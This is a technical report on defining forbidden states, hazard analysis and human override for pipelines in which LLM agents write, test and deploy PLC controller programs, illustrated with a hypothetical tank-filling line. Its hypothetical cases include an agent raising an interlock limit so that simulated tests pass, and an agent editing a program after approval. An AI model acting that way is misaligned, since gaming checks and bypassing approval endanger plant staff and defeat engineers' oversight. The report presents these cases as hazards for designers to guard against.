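# Forbidden System States and Human Override in Automated Engineering Pipelines

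## Automated engineering pipelines and the terms used to describe them

An automated engineering pipeline is a series of automated steps that change, check and release engineering data, the files and records people use to build and run technical systems. Software developers use these pipelines to deploy new versions of a program, and engineers have adopted them for industrial control systems. In some pipelines, a language model now writes a controller program, tests it and loads it onto the machine.

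An error in these files can damage equipment or hurt someone. Designers therefore define forbidden states, which the system must never enter. "State" here means the values at one moment of everything about the system that affects safety, including its data. Designers also give people an override, the power to stop, refuse, replace or reverse the automation's actions.

### Controllers and engineering data

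In a factory, the pipeline usually ends at a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives devices such as motors, valves and conveyors. The controller repeatedly reads all its inputs, runs its program and writes its outputs, typically every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025, *Spec2Control*). Much of the program deals with setpoints, which are target values for quantities such as level or temperature, and with interlocks, which tie one device to the condition of another. For instance, an interlock may stop a pump when the level in the tank it feeds is high. *Spec2Control* uses the example of a fertiliser plant where acid may flow into the reactor only while the level is between 20% and 90% of capacity.

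Engineering data includes design models, simulation inputs, tables of setpoints, network configurations and database schemas, as well as the program itself. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) built an assistant for PLC programming and had to give it three kinds of file for a single demonstration machine: a list of inputs and outputs with their addresses and meanings, a table of device labels, and pieces of the existing control program. They also had to explain where the magazines of parts stood and which way the belt ran, because the files did not record the physical layout.

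A wrong value in a file has no effect until a machine reads it under conditions where the value matters, which can take months. The usual first check is to compile the program, which translates the source code into something a controller can run. The compiler checks spelling, data types and names, but not whether a number is right. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a refinery task. The written requirement called for a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed, but an AI agent's draft used one fixed value for both. The draft compiled cleanly, and the mistake was found only when a test forced the low-flow condition and the output read 2,500. Without that test, the program would have behaved correctly until the first day of low flow.

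Changing a working program can also break functions that nobody meant to change. *Verifying Correctness of PLC Software during System Evolution using Model Containment Approach* (2025) describes the usual safeguards, simulation and repeated regression tests, as slow, incomplete and dependent on expert knowledge.

### The path of a change

In a hypothetical tank-filling line, a pump fills a 1,000-litre tank, a sensor measures the level, and a programmable logic controller (PLC) stops the pump when the level reaches the setpoint for the current product. The setpoints are stored in a table with one row per product. Separately, an interlock in the program stops the pump if the level passes 900 litres. Plant staff now want to add a product that needs 850 litres and must be pumped slowly near the end of the fill because it foams. They assign an AI agent to add a row to the table and change some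 lines of the program.

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It receives a goal and some context, picks an action, reads the result and repeats this until it judges that the goal has been reached. Each action is a tool call, in which the model outputs the name of a tool and its input values, and ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result. The agent on the tank line has tools for editing files, compiling, running a simulation and loading a program onto the PLC. The damage it can cause depends largely on what those tools can access.

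The agent first proposes a change by editing a copy of the table and the program and submitting the difference between the old and new versions. *Accelerating Control Systems with GitOps* (2025) describes a control-system pipeline in which every configuration change must be submitted this way. Colleagues can then review the change, and the pipeline keeps a record of who changed what.

The pipeline then runs automated checks, which compile the program, scan the code for known kinds of fault and run short tests on individual parts. A gate is a check that can allow, block or replace an action before it takes effect. On the tank line, a gate might reject any table row with a setpoint above 900 litres. If a change fails a check, the pipeline returns it to the agent, which tries again. A single request may go through this loop many times before a person sees it.

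A proposal that passes goes into simulation, often on a digital twin, a software counterpart of the plant that exchanges data with the real one. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes a twin that gives an agent the current condition of the equipment and functions for acting on it. For the tank line, a simple model of the tank, pump and sensor would be enough. The agent runs several simulated fills and compares the levels with the setpoint. The results are reliable only if the simulation's assumptions about timing are right. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift, which goes up empty whenever the gripper closes more slowly than the programmer allowed for.

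The pipeline then stops at an approval point and waits for an engineer, who reads the difference and the test results and accepts or refuses the change. If the engineer accepts, the pipeline releases the change, which means it packages this exact version, gives it an identifier and stores it where the deployment tool will fetch it. The tool then loads the program onto the PLC, and the line starts filling using the new setpoint.

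Pipelines differ in which steps require a person. *A Model-Driven Digital Twin for the Systematic Improvement of DevOps Pipelines* (2026) lists the usual stages for software as build, test, package, trial installation and production, arranged so that any change that passes validation could go live at the push of a button. Kersting and Benndorf's assistant requires more human involvement. It has four levels of access (advice, code, compilation and deployment), and an engineer must start the compilation and confirm the deployment. The extra caution makes sense for machinery, because reinstalling the previous version will often repair a web page but can't undo a product spill.

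### What agents do in such pipelines in 2026

Tu and colleagues at Midea's AI research centre and the robot maker KUKA built a system that covers most of this path. It looks up the names and interfaces in an existing project, writes the requested logic, compiles it, loads a test copy into a running controller environment, forces inputs and reads the outputs. The agent may repair the code up to twice for each required check that fails, and the surrounding software determines whether the result counts as finished.

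Tu and colleagues tested the system on 65 tasks adapted from written descriptions of ten industrial plants, and scored each program by how closely its outputs matched those of a hidden reference program. The score averaged 52.2 out of 100 across seven language models, compared with 31.4 for the best earlier system. The highest score was 65.4, with GPT-5.5. Results were better for stand-alone blocks of code. On 117 such tasks, an average of 72.6% passed, meaning that a formal checker confirmed at least four fifths of the required properties.

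Those results come from a test environment. Tu and colleagues also report use inside KUKA, where several internal projects saved an average of 45% of PLC development time. That figure comes from the company's own project reports rather than a controlled comparison, and it measures working time, not how often the finished programs were correct.

Results in this field depend heavily on what is measured. Koziolek and colleagues at the automation company ABB report that their system made 98.6% of the connections between control blocks correctly, on 65 test cases drawn from the same ten plant descriptions. The 98.6% is the share of correct connections in a diagram, whereas the 52.2 is based on comparing the behaviour of running programs, with a zero for any program that fails to compile or start. A diagram with nearly all its connections right can still contain a wrong one that lets a tank overflow.

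*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) reports less favorable results from a company that programs industrial robots for its customers' production lines. The researchers watched four engineers on two working days, eight weeks apart. The engineers did six types of task from their ordinary work, some with an AI agent and some without, under time limits set by their team lead. With the agent, they finished 3 of 12 tasks in time on the first day and 1 of 9 on the second, when one engineer was absent. Without it, they finished 9 of 12 and 5 of 9. Only one type of task, generating many near-identical movement routines, went as well or better with the agent on both days.

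Four people are too few to generalise from, and the team lead knew which solutions came from the agent when he graded them. The agent ran on an openly available model on a single local graphics processor because customer data could not leave the building. The engineers, who were mostly new to the agent, asked it for every trivial edit, down to single commas, and in the long conversations that resulted it drifted away from correct solutions.

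Access to simulation probably explains part of the gap between the two settings. The robot company tests its programs in a virtual station, a simulated robot cell, before they go to the real robots, but the agent had no access to that simulation and worked from the code alone. Tu and colleagues measured the effect of such access for one of their models. The model scored 43.7 with a review of the requirement and compilation, and 54.1 when they added tests on a running controller.

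Agents can also operate equipment directly instead of preparing programs for it. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) let agents run a simulated factory of six modules around a conveyor, using tool calls to move plates, insert blocks and inspect the product. Over nine production tasks with ten runs each, the agents fulfilled 87% to 93% of the orders, depending on how the researchers divided the work among them. The hardest task for two of the three arrangements involved a broken stretch of belt, where the command to move a plate reported success but the plate did not move. A single agent worked around the fault in four of ten runs, a group of equals in five, and a group under a coordinating agent in all ten. For real hardware, Köhle and colleagues suggest returning to a pipeline in which agents would work out the sequence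 of commands in simulation and an engineer would review and approve it before it reached a machine.

It is less clear how much of this has reached working plants. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, reviewed 88 publications and placed 75.0% of the systems between laboratory validation and demonstration. Only eight, or 9.1%, came near operational use. Their search ended in September 2025, so it excludes later work, including KUKA's. The newer systems are somewhat closer to operational use, but their success rates still come from simulations and test environments. Kersting and Benndorf deployed programs to a physical demonstration plant that sorts coloured metal discs, but have not yet published a quantitative evaluation.

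### Three states to avoid

On the tank line, three states would count as failures however well the rest of the work went.

The most obvious forbidden state is an overflowing tank. A mistyped setpoint of 8,500 litres would not cause an overflow by itself, because the interlock would still cut the pump at 900 litres. But if foam kept tripping the interlock during simulated fills, the agent might raise the interlock's limit to 1,000 litres so that the test passes. Each edit might look reasonable on its own, but together they could let the tank overflow. Engineers therefore examine the trace, which is the sequence of actions or states the system has gone through, as well as the latest step.

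In another bad state, the running program differs from the approved one. An engineer may have patched the controller during a night shift, or the agent may have made one last edit after the approval. The line may still fill correctly, but the test results and the engineer's signature belong to a different program, and nobody knows what the tests would show for the running one. Tu and colleagues guard against a version of this by voiding all earlier test results after any edit and requiring the delivered file to match the last successfully compiled one by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The pipeline in *Accelerating Control Systems with GitOps* keeps checking after release by continually comparing what is running with what the stored files specify.

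The line is also at risk if no restorable copy of the plant data exists. The agent might overwrite the only backup with its new version, or delete old files to free disk space. Deployment can also erase data. In Kersting and Benndorf's demonstration, the engineer chose to delete the controller's retained values while loading a new program. That did no harm on a demonstration machine, but in a plant some of those values may exist nowhere else. The tank looks the same afterwards, so nobody notices the loss until they need the old data.

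That loss also weakens the override. An operator on the tank line can stop the pump, which brings the line to its safe state, a condition it can hold without harm. In this state, the pump is off and the inlet valve is shut. An engineer can refuse the change at the approval point or enter a different setpoint, but she cannot reverse the change after deployment without a copy of the previous version.

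Anyone who builds or runs such a pipeline therefore has to decide what the system should forbid and define it precisely enough for a machine to check. They also have to work out how people can step in, and whether those people will have the time, information and means to do so. Finally, they need a way to know whether the limits and overrides work. Months without an overflow are not enough evidence, because an interlock that has never had to trip may have been broken since it was installed.

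## What a forbidden state is and how designers identify one

Before a machine can check for an overflow, someone has to decide which combinations of values count as one. On the tank line, the state includes the level, the pump speed, the valve position, the setpoints, the interlock's limit and the version of the running program. The tank can overflow at any pump speed and with any product in it, so "overflow" covers many states that have only the level in common. So when engineers refer to a forbidden state, they usually mean a set of states that no trace may enter. For the overflow, the set contains every state in which the level has reached 1,000 litres, the rim of the tank.

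The condition that describes all states outside the forbidden set, here "the level is below 1,000 litres", is an invariant if it holds in every state the system can reach. In symbols, if S is the set of all states and F the forbidden set, every state in every trace s₀, s₁, s₂, … must lie in S \ F. RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties* split the proof of an invariant into two parts. An engineer on the tank line would show that the level is below the rim at start-up, and that no step from any reachable state takes it to the rim.

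### Safety properties and liveness properties

Some requirements on the tank line, such as the requirement that the tank fill, are not about avoiding a state. Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the standard account of the difference between these two kinds of requirement in *Defining Liveness*. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that ends repeats its last state forever. A property is the set of sequences that meet a requirement.

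A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If an execution σ violates a safety property P, then at some point the damage is irreparable. Some finite beginning of σ, consisting of its first i states, has no continuation β that would bring the whole sequence back into P:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

Computer scientists call the beginning of a log a bad prefix if it violates a safety property no matter what happens later. "The level never reaches 1,000 litres" is a safety property of the tank line. The log up to the moment the level first reaches 1,000 litres is a bad prefix, because draining the tank afterwards does not undo the overflow.

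A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "every fill that starts eventually reaches its setpoint." Every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property, so there are no bad prefixes. If the tank is half empty after three hours, a very slow pump may still fill it, so no finite log can prove a violation. Adding a deadline, as in "every fill reaches its setpoint within 20 minutes," makes this a safety property, because an unfinished fill at minute 21 is a bad prefix. Engineers often add deadlines because an automated check can detect a violation only when there is a bad prefix.

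Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the pump runs until the level reaches the setpoint" combines "the pump never stops below the setpoint" with "the level eventually reaches the setpoint". To prove this for any property P, take the smallest safety property that contains P. It may include extra executions, which violate P without ever becoming irreparable. Let L be the set of all executions except these extra ones. The intersection of L and the larger safety property is exactly P.

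It remains to show that L is a liveness property. Suppose some finite beginning had no continuation in L. Then all its continuations would be among the extra executions, and removing them would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P. This contradicts the choice of the smallest such property.

The result means that a list of forbidden states is only part of a specification. The designer also has to write down what the line must achieve, because a pump that never starts will never overflow the tank, and a pipeline that refuses every change will never deploy an unapproved program.

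### Hazards, faults, failures and forbidden actions

The closest term in safety engineering to a forbidden state is a hazard. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind blows the gas away from a nearby town. A hazard must also be something to prevent. An aircraft in flight could crash, but flying is its purpose, so "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard.

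Designers turn a hazard into a forbidden state by deciding to forbid it and setting an exact boundary. For example, an analyst might record "product escapes from the tank" as a hazard in a workshop. The designers may then forbid it and set the boundary at 1,000 litres, or they may put a basin under the tank and accept an occasional spill.

Faults and failures concern parts of a system. A float that sticks in the level sensor is a fault, and the sensor fails when it reads 400 litres while the tank holds 700. If the pump is off, the line can still be in an acceptable state with a stuck float. A system can also enter a forbidden state when no part has failed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the spacecraft's engines at touchdown. Engineers expected the landing legs to produce a false signal when they unfolded, but nobody had included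 this in the software requirements. When the legs unfolded, the software treated the signal as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

A rule such as "never delete a backup" forbids an action. Such rules are easy to check because a command filter can often apply them using only the command itself. But deleting a backup is harmless when four others exist and ruinous when none do. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would leave a command out of the design if it were unsafe in every context. A forbidden state can also arise without anyone acting, for example when a leaking inlet valve fills a tank overnight.

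Finally, some states are undesirable but tolerable. The tank may stop at 840 litres instead of 850, or foam may trip the interlock and delay the shift by ten minutes. Engineers weigh such nuisances against speed and cost. They should leave these states off the forbidden list, because otherwise a gate will keep stopping work over problems an operator would tolerate.

### Three hard cases

The definition is harder to apply when values are harmful only in combination, as with the mistyped setpoint and the raised interlock limit, which let the tank overflow only when they occur together. A state includes all the values at one moment, so this pair belongs to the forbidden set. But the setpoint is in a table and the limit is in the program, so a check that reads one file at a time will miss the combination. Engineers can check both files together, or they can forbid more than necessary by rejecting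 every interlock limit above 900 litres. The second rule is simpler. It excludes some harmless states, but it remains valid when someone later edits the table.

Sometimes each state is harmless on its own and only their order causes damage. Suppose the line fills a product that contains nuts and then, without a rinse, one sold as nut-free. A tank holding either product looks fine at any given moment. Alpern and Schneider give the example of a first-come-first-served queue, where serving a request is wrong only if an older one is still waiting. They class the first-come-first-served rule as a safety property because a violation happens at an identifiable point.

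An engineer can turn such a rule into a forbidden state by adding memory to the state. On the tank line, two extra fields would record the last product and whether a rinse has followed it. The system would then be in a forbidden state if it were filling a nut-free product after one that contained nuts, with no rinse in between. This works in principle for every safety property, because the record could hold the entire trace so far, and the forbidden states would be the bad prefixes. A real pipeline needs a much shorter record and has to keep it where the agent cannot edit it.

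Forbidden states are hardest to define when they depend on judgement. Suppose no file sent to an outside company may contain confidential data. Two engineers may disagree about whether a setpoint reveals a recipe. A new customer contract can also change whether a file's contents are confidential, even if the file stays the same. Designers need a test for "contains confidential data" before they can say exactly which states are forbidden.

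The engineers could label files by hand, list the fields that must stay in the plant, or have a person or a classifier decide each case. Any such test produces a set that only approximates what they meant. The gate will miss violations where the set is too small and block transfers wrongly where it is too large. It enforces a rule like "no file labelled confidential leaves the plant network", so the accuracy of the labels needs its own check. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts against a related mistake, writing "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" as a hazard, because the hazard should define what "unsafe" means.

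### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

An exact definition helps only with states that someone has thought of, so engineers use structured hazard analysis to look for others. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as a problem of inadequate control. Its users look for commands that could put the system into a hazardous state, whether or not a part has failed.

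The analysis begins with losses, meaning anything the system's stakeholders refuse to accept. For the tank line, these could be injury to a person (L-1), spilled product or damaged equipment (L-2), and loss of data the plant needs to run (L-3).

Next come the hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep to about seven to ten, to describe the whole system and to link each hazard to its losses. "Sensor failure" does not qualify, because it is a possible cause of a hazard. The tank line has at least these three:

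- H-1: The level in the tank reaches 1,000 litres [L-1, L-2].
- H-2: The line runs a program or setpoint table that differs from the approved one [L-1, L-2].
- H-3: No restorable copy of the plant data exists [L-3].

Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* analyzes a similar plant, a reactor that uses a toxic catalyst. It lists the release of the toxic chemical and the inability to produce the product as hazards, so an analyst can count lost production as a hazard too.

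Inverting a hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, such as "the level must stay below 1,000 litres". Analysts can also write constraints for when prevention fails, for example "if the running program differs from the approved one, the plant must detect this and bring the line to its safe state".

The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command whom and what information comes back. In the tank pipeline, the agent submits changes, the engineer accepts or refuses them, the deployment tool loads files onto the PLC, and the PLC switches the pump and the valve. An operator can also stop the line at the PLC. The level reading goes to the PLC, and the test results go to the agent and the engineer. An arrow means only that the sender can issue a command, and the analysts do not assume that the receiver will carry it out.

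Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a gap. The engineer in this pipeline sees the difference between two versions and the test results, but she can't see whether the tank is filling at that moment, so she could approve a load in the middle of a fill.

The analysts then ask how each command could lead to a hazard, using STPA's four categories. The table applies these categories to one command, the deployment tool's instruction to load new files onto the PLC.

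| How the command can be unsafe | Example from the tank pipeline |
|---|---|
| Not given | The tool does not load a corrected program after engineers find that the running one ignores the interlock [H-1]. |
| Given | The tool loads a program with an interlock limit above 900 litres [H-1], or a version that differs from the approved one [H-2]. |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The tool loads the new files before it has copied the old ones [H-3], or while the tank is filling [H-1]. |
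| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The tool stops after the setpoint table and before the program, so the line runs a mixture that nobody approved [H-2]. |

Each entry has to state the actual condition that makes the command unsafe, rather than what the controller believes. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an entry even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might fail.

In the last step, the analysts write scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could occur. For example, the tool might load an unapproved version because the agent edited the file after approval and the tool always fetches the newest one. The analysts also consider correct commands that have no effect. The connection might drop halfway through a load while the tool reports success, as the conveyor command did on the broken belt in Köhle and colleagues' simulated factory.

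Inverting the unsafe commands, with details from the scenarios, gives constraints that a programmer can work from. Three of them are:

1. The deployment tool must not load a program whose interlock limit is above 900 litres [H-1].
2. The deployment tool must load only files whose hashes match those of the files the engineer approved [H-2].
3. The deployment tool must not start loading until it has copied the current program, setpoints and retained values, and has restored that copy successfully on a test controller [H-3].

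A gate can check the interlock limit by reading the program, but it needs a record of the approval to compare hashes and a record of the trial restore to check the backup rule. All three constraints apply only to the deployment tool. An engineer who patches the PLC from a laptop can still cause H-2, so the analysts also have to add her to the control structure and analyze her commands.

### Comparison with HAZOP and fault trees

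Process engineers are more likely to know the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as a structured examination of a process for problems that could endanger people or equipment or hinder operation. A leader takes a team of five or six specialists through the design, using guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to prompt discussion of how each part could deviate from what the designers intended. On the tank line, "more flow" would prompt the team to consider a pump that runs too fast near the end of a fill.

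Fault tree analysis starts from one undesired event and works down to its causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst breaks each event into causes joined by "and" or "or" until only basic events remain, then looks for the minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of basic events that are enough to cause the undesired event.

A simple tree for the overflow shows what the method is good at. The pump runs too long if the normal stop at the setpoint does not work and the interlock does not work either. The normal stop does not work if the setpoint is too high (A) or the sensor reads too low (R). The interlock does not work if its limit is too high (B) or the sensor reads too low (R). The combination simplifies to:

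(A or R) and (B or R) = R or (A and B)

The overflow therefore has two minimal cut sets, the pair of wrong numbers and the faulty sensor on its own. The interlock relies on the same sensor as the normal stop, so it is not an independent second protection. None of the three constraints above would prevent an overflow caused by a fault in that sensor. An STPA team could also find this problem when it writes scenarios about false feedback.

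Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. Leveson (2003) had already judged an STPA more complete than a fault tree analysis of the same system. Leveson invented the method, and the handbook cites workshop presentations for the broader claim. Two published comparisons by other researchers had more mixed results.

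Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works upwards from the possible failures of each component. The groups applied each method to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system). On average, STPA produced 44.3% of the safety requirements, FMEA 32.6% and fault trees 23.1%. STPA also took the longest, averaging 116 minutes compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees.

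These percentages are less informative than they look. They add up to 100, so they are shares of everything the students reported, not of the requirements that exist. A method that leads people to split one requirement into two would score higher. Each group also handed in one joint list per task, so the experiment compares nine lists written by people with little experience in safety analysis.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system and compared the result with their earlier STPA of the same system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA 22. Eight appeared only in the FMEA, which contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do. Eleven of the STPA hazards had no counterpart in the FMEA, though the article's diagram shows nine because some STPA hazards matched two FMEA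 entries each. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors. Neither analysis found a hazard from human error, and Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves too little human input. The engineering pipeline has an approval point and an operator with a stop button, so this result is weak evidence of how well either method would find human errors there.

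Neither study included HAZOP. Sulaman and colleagues also ran only one analysis per method on a single system, so they cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analysts. Still, the partial overlap in findings is a good reason to use two methods on a system where a missed hazard would have serious consequences.

### Listing permitted states instead

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. After merging entries that describe the same hazard, FMEA found 19 and STPA found 22, with 11 in common. STPA found 11 of FMEA's 19 hazards, or 58%. If it found the same share of all hazards in the system, there would be about 38, eight more than the 30 the two methods found together. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two catches. The true number of hazards is probably higher, because the calculation assumes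 that the methods find hazards independently, but obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists.

The main objection to lists of forbidden states is that nobody can be sure a list is complete. Leveson and Thomas say that their four categories of unsafe command are provably complete, which may well be right, but the analyst still has to think of the situations that belong in each category. A gate will let through anything the analyst forgot. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework that checks AI-generated advice for industrial plants against written plant rules, has the same weakness. According to its documentation, incomplete procedures or incorrect safety constraints can produce misleading verdicts, and people should review every rule and record where it came from.

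Designers can instead list the permitted states. An allow-list of this kind blocks every state that is not on it, while a deny-list blocks only the states that are. For the tank line, an allow-list might contain setpoints from 100 to 850 litres, an interlock limit of exactly 900 and four program versions identified by their hashes. It would block a setpoint of 8,500 even if nobody had anticipated that typing error. Leaving a legitimate state off an allow-list causes a false block, which somebody will at least notice, whereas the gate misses a dangerous state left off a deny-list.

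To avoid those false blocks, the plant staff have to foresee everything the line may legitimately do, including cleaning, maintenance, start-up after a power cut and production runs for products that customers have not yet ordered. Someone has to review each addition to the list of permitted states, and production may have to wait. Under that pressure, people tend to widen the list until it permits nearly everything.

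An allow-list also cannot name every permitted state individually, since even ten quantities with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations. Engineers therefore write ranges, which admit combinations that nobody has examined. On the tank line, for example, a setpoint of 850 litres and full pump speed are each permitted, but together they make the new product foam. The list is also limited to what the system records. If no sensor measures foam, a foaming state looks the same as a permitted one.

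An allow-list works best when the permitted values are few and people choose them deliberately, as with program versions, network addresses and the controllers a tool may write to. Levels, temperatures and speeds vary constantly, so limits from a hazard analysis usually suit them better. The tank line could reasonably use both an allow-list of program hashes and a forbidden range of levels.

### Language models in hazard analysis

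A language model might help people remember hazards they would otherwise forget. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) present free software that uses language models to fill in parts of an STPA. They tested it on STPA models that requirements engineers and researchers had built for real systems, and report that the language models completed the tasks with high accuracy.

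A larger test in the car industry gave much weaker results. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from hazard analyses that certified engineers had carried out in industrial projects. All the cases involve the same malfunction, in which a car produces unrequested drive force, but they differ in situational details such as the road, the weather, the speeds and the other people nearby. Nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, had to describe the hazard and then rate the risk. Each model received three solved examples with every case.

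The rating follows ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. An analyst judges how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and how easily people could avoid the harm. A fixed table converts these three judgements into a safety level from A to D, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. Wu and colleagues scored the models with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 for the safety level.

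Even very simple rules came close to this. Wu and colleagues wrote a small program that used such rules. For example, it rated the chance of avoiding harm only by whether a driver was present and how near the other road user was. The program scored 0.171 for the safety level and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On the avoidability rating alone, it beat 13 of them.

When asked to write out their reasoning before answering, the models more often made the dangerous error of rating a case QM when the engineers had placed it at level A, B or C. The share of these cases rated QM rose from 14.9% with the examples alone to 41.0% with written reasoning. For level C, the highest in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Overall accuracy hid the problem in some models. One version of Qwen3.5 went from 23.7% to 53.3% correct with written reasoning. Because QM ratings are common in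 the data, a model can improve its accuracy by choosing QM more often while missing more of the serious cases.

A second language model graded the answers against the engineers' texts, and its grades agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 180. All nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 at naming the people at risk when given only the examples, but the best score for describing the chain of events leading to the accident was 0.200. Models often left out details such as a bend or a slippery surface. In one published example, the model did not mention that the road ran downhill, but the printed scenario does not mention a slope either. Some of the low scores may therefore come from reference texts that included information the model was not given.

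The test covers one malfunction in one industry, and the engineers agreed on only about 90% of the ratings before a senior colleague settled the rest. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that models should list hazards and engineers should rate them. An engineer can delete a far-fetched hazard from a model's list in seconds, but a serious hazard that the model rates QM may never be reviewed again. Wu and colleagues likewise recommend using the models to explore hazards and support documentation, and advise against leaving the risk rating to them.

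Someone must also translate the finished constraints into a form that a machine can check. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that this step is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary sentences into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the original meaning. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of their main findings as very low, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow fields. On the tank line, a mistranslation could turn "Copy the old program before loading the new one" into a rule that only requires a backup file to exist, which an empty file would satisfy.

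## How early a system must act to avoid a forbidden state

Suppose the plant staff set a limit of 950 litres for the tank, 50 litres below the rim, to leave room for foam. The tank now contains 945 litres, the pump is adding 10 litres a second, and the inlet valve takes five seconds to close. Even if an operator presses the stop button now, up to 50 litres will run in before the valve shuts, and the level will pass the limit.

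Designers must also forbid every state from which the system can reach a forbidden state before the automation or a person can prevent it, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. How many states this adds depends on which events the automation or a person can prevent and how quickly their commands take effect.

### Supervisory control theory

In the 1980s, control theorists developed a general method for finding these states. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes it for systems that change through separate events, such as a customer joining a queue or a machine finishing a task. The paper calls an event controllable if a control program, the supervisor, can prevent it. Machine breakdowns and lost network packets are uncontrollable. On the tank line, a gate can block the agent's request to load a program, but it can't prevent a power cut or stop a timer already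 running on another server.

The supervisor observes the events so far and decides which controllable events may happen next. Its designers must therefore choose rules that uncontrollable events cannot break. Let L be the set of event sequences that are physically possible, K the set the designers want to permit (including the beginning of every permitted sequence), and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. A supervisor can enforce K exactly only if

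KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

If an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted sequence of events, the longer sequence must also be permitted. When K, the set of permitted sequences, fails this condition, the designers have to permit less. Ramadge and Wonham showed that K always has a single largest subset that meets the condition, so there is one least restrictive way to enforce the rules. If that subset is empty, no supervisor can enforce them.

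With forbidden states, the calculation runs backwards. It starts with the forbidden set F and repeatedly adds the states from which an uncontrollable event leads into the set:

B₀ = F

Bₖ₊₁ = Bₖ ∪ {s : some uncontrollable event leads from s into Bₖ}

The calculation stops when a round adds no states to the set. The supervisor then disables every controllable event that leads into the final set. If the system's starting state is in that set, no supervisor can guarantee that the system will avoid a forbidden state.

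Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each doorway serves only one of the animals, and the supervisor can shut every door except one, which the cat uses to move between rooms 1 and 3. If the cat is in room 1 and the mouse is in room 3, they have not met, but the cat can walk in at any moment, so the calculation adds that state to the forbidden ones. The finished supervisor lets the first animal to leave its starting room move around and keeps the other shut in its own.

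Ramadge and Wonham also require that the system always be able to complete its task, which in the maze means that both animals can return to their starting rooms. This rules out keeping the animals apart by shutting them both in for good. The designer therefore also removes states from which the task can't be completed. This may expose new states from which an uncontrollable event leads somewhere forbidden, so the designer alternates between the two kinds of removal until neither removes any more states.

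### An outdated approval in a release queue

The same calculation can reveal a flaw in the tank line's release process. Suppose the agent puts version 1 of a program in a queue, and the engineer's approval turns on a flag. At 2 a.m., a timer loads whatever is in the queue if the flag is on. After the engineer approves version 1, the agent notices a mistake and replaces version 1 with version 2. The flag stays on, so the timer loads a program nobody has reviewed.

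The gate can refuse the agent's submissions, which makes them controllable. It can't prevent the engineer from approving or the timer from running out. The process has six states:

| State | What can happen next | Result of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version 1 is queued and under review | The engineer approves (to 2), or the agent submits version 2 (to 3) | Permitted |
| 2. Version 1 is queued and the flag is on | The timer loads version 1 (to 5), or the agent submits version 2 (to 4) | Permitted |
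| 3. Version 2 is queued while the engineer is still reading version 1 | The engineer approves (to 4) | Added in round 2 |
| 4. Version 2 is queued and the flag is still on from version 1 | The timer loads version 2 (to 6) | Added in round 1 |
| 5. Version 1 is running | Nothing more | Permitted |
| 6. Version 2 is running without approval | Nothing more | Forbidden from the start |

The first round adds state 4, because the timer leads from there to the forbidden state. The second adds state 3, because the engineer may approve what is on her screen without knowing that the queue has changed. The third adds nothing, because states 1 and 2 lead to any of these states only through a submission that the gate can refuse. The supervisor must therefore refuse new versions from the start of the review until the timer has run.

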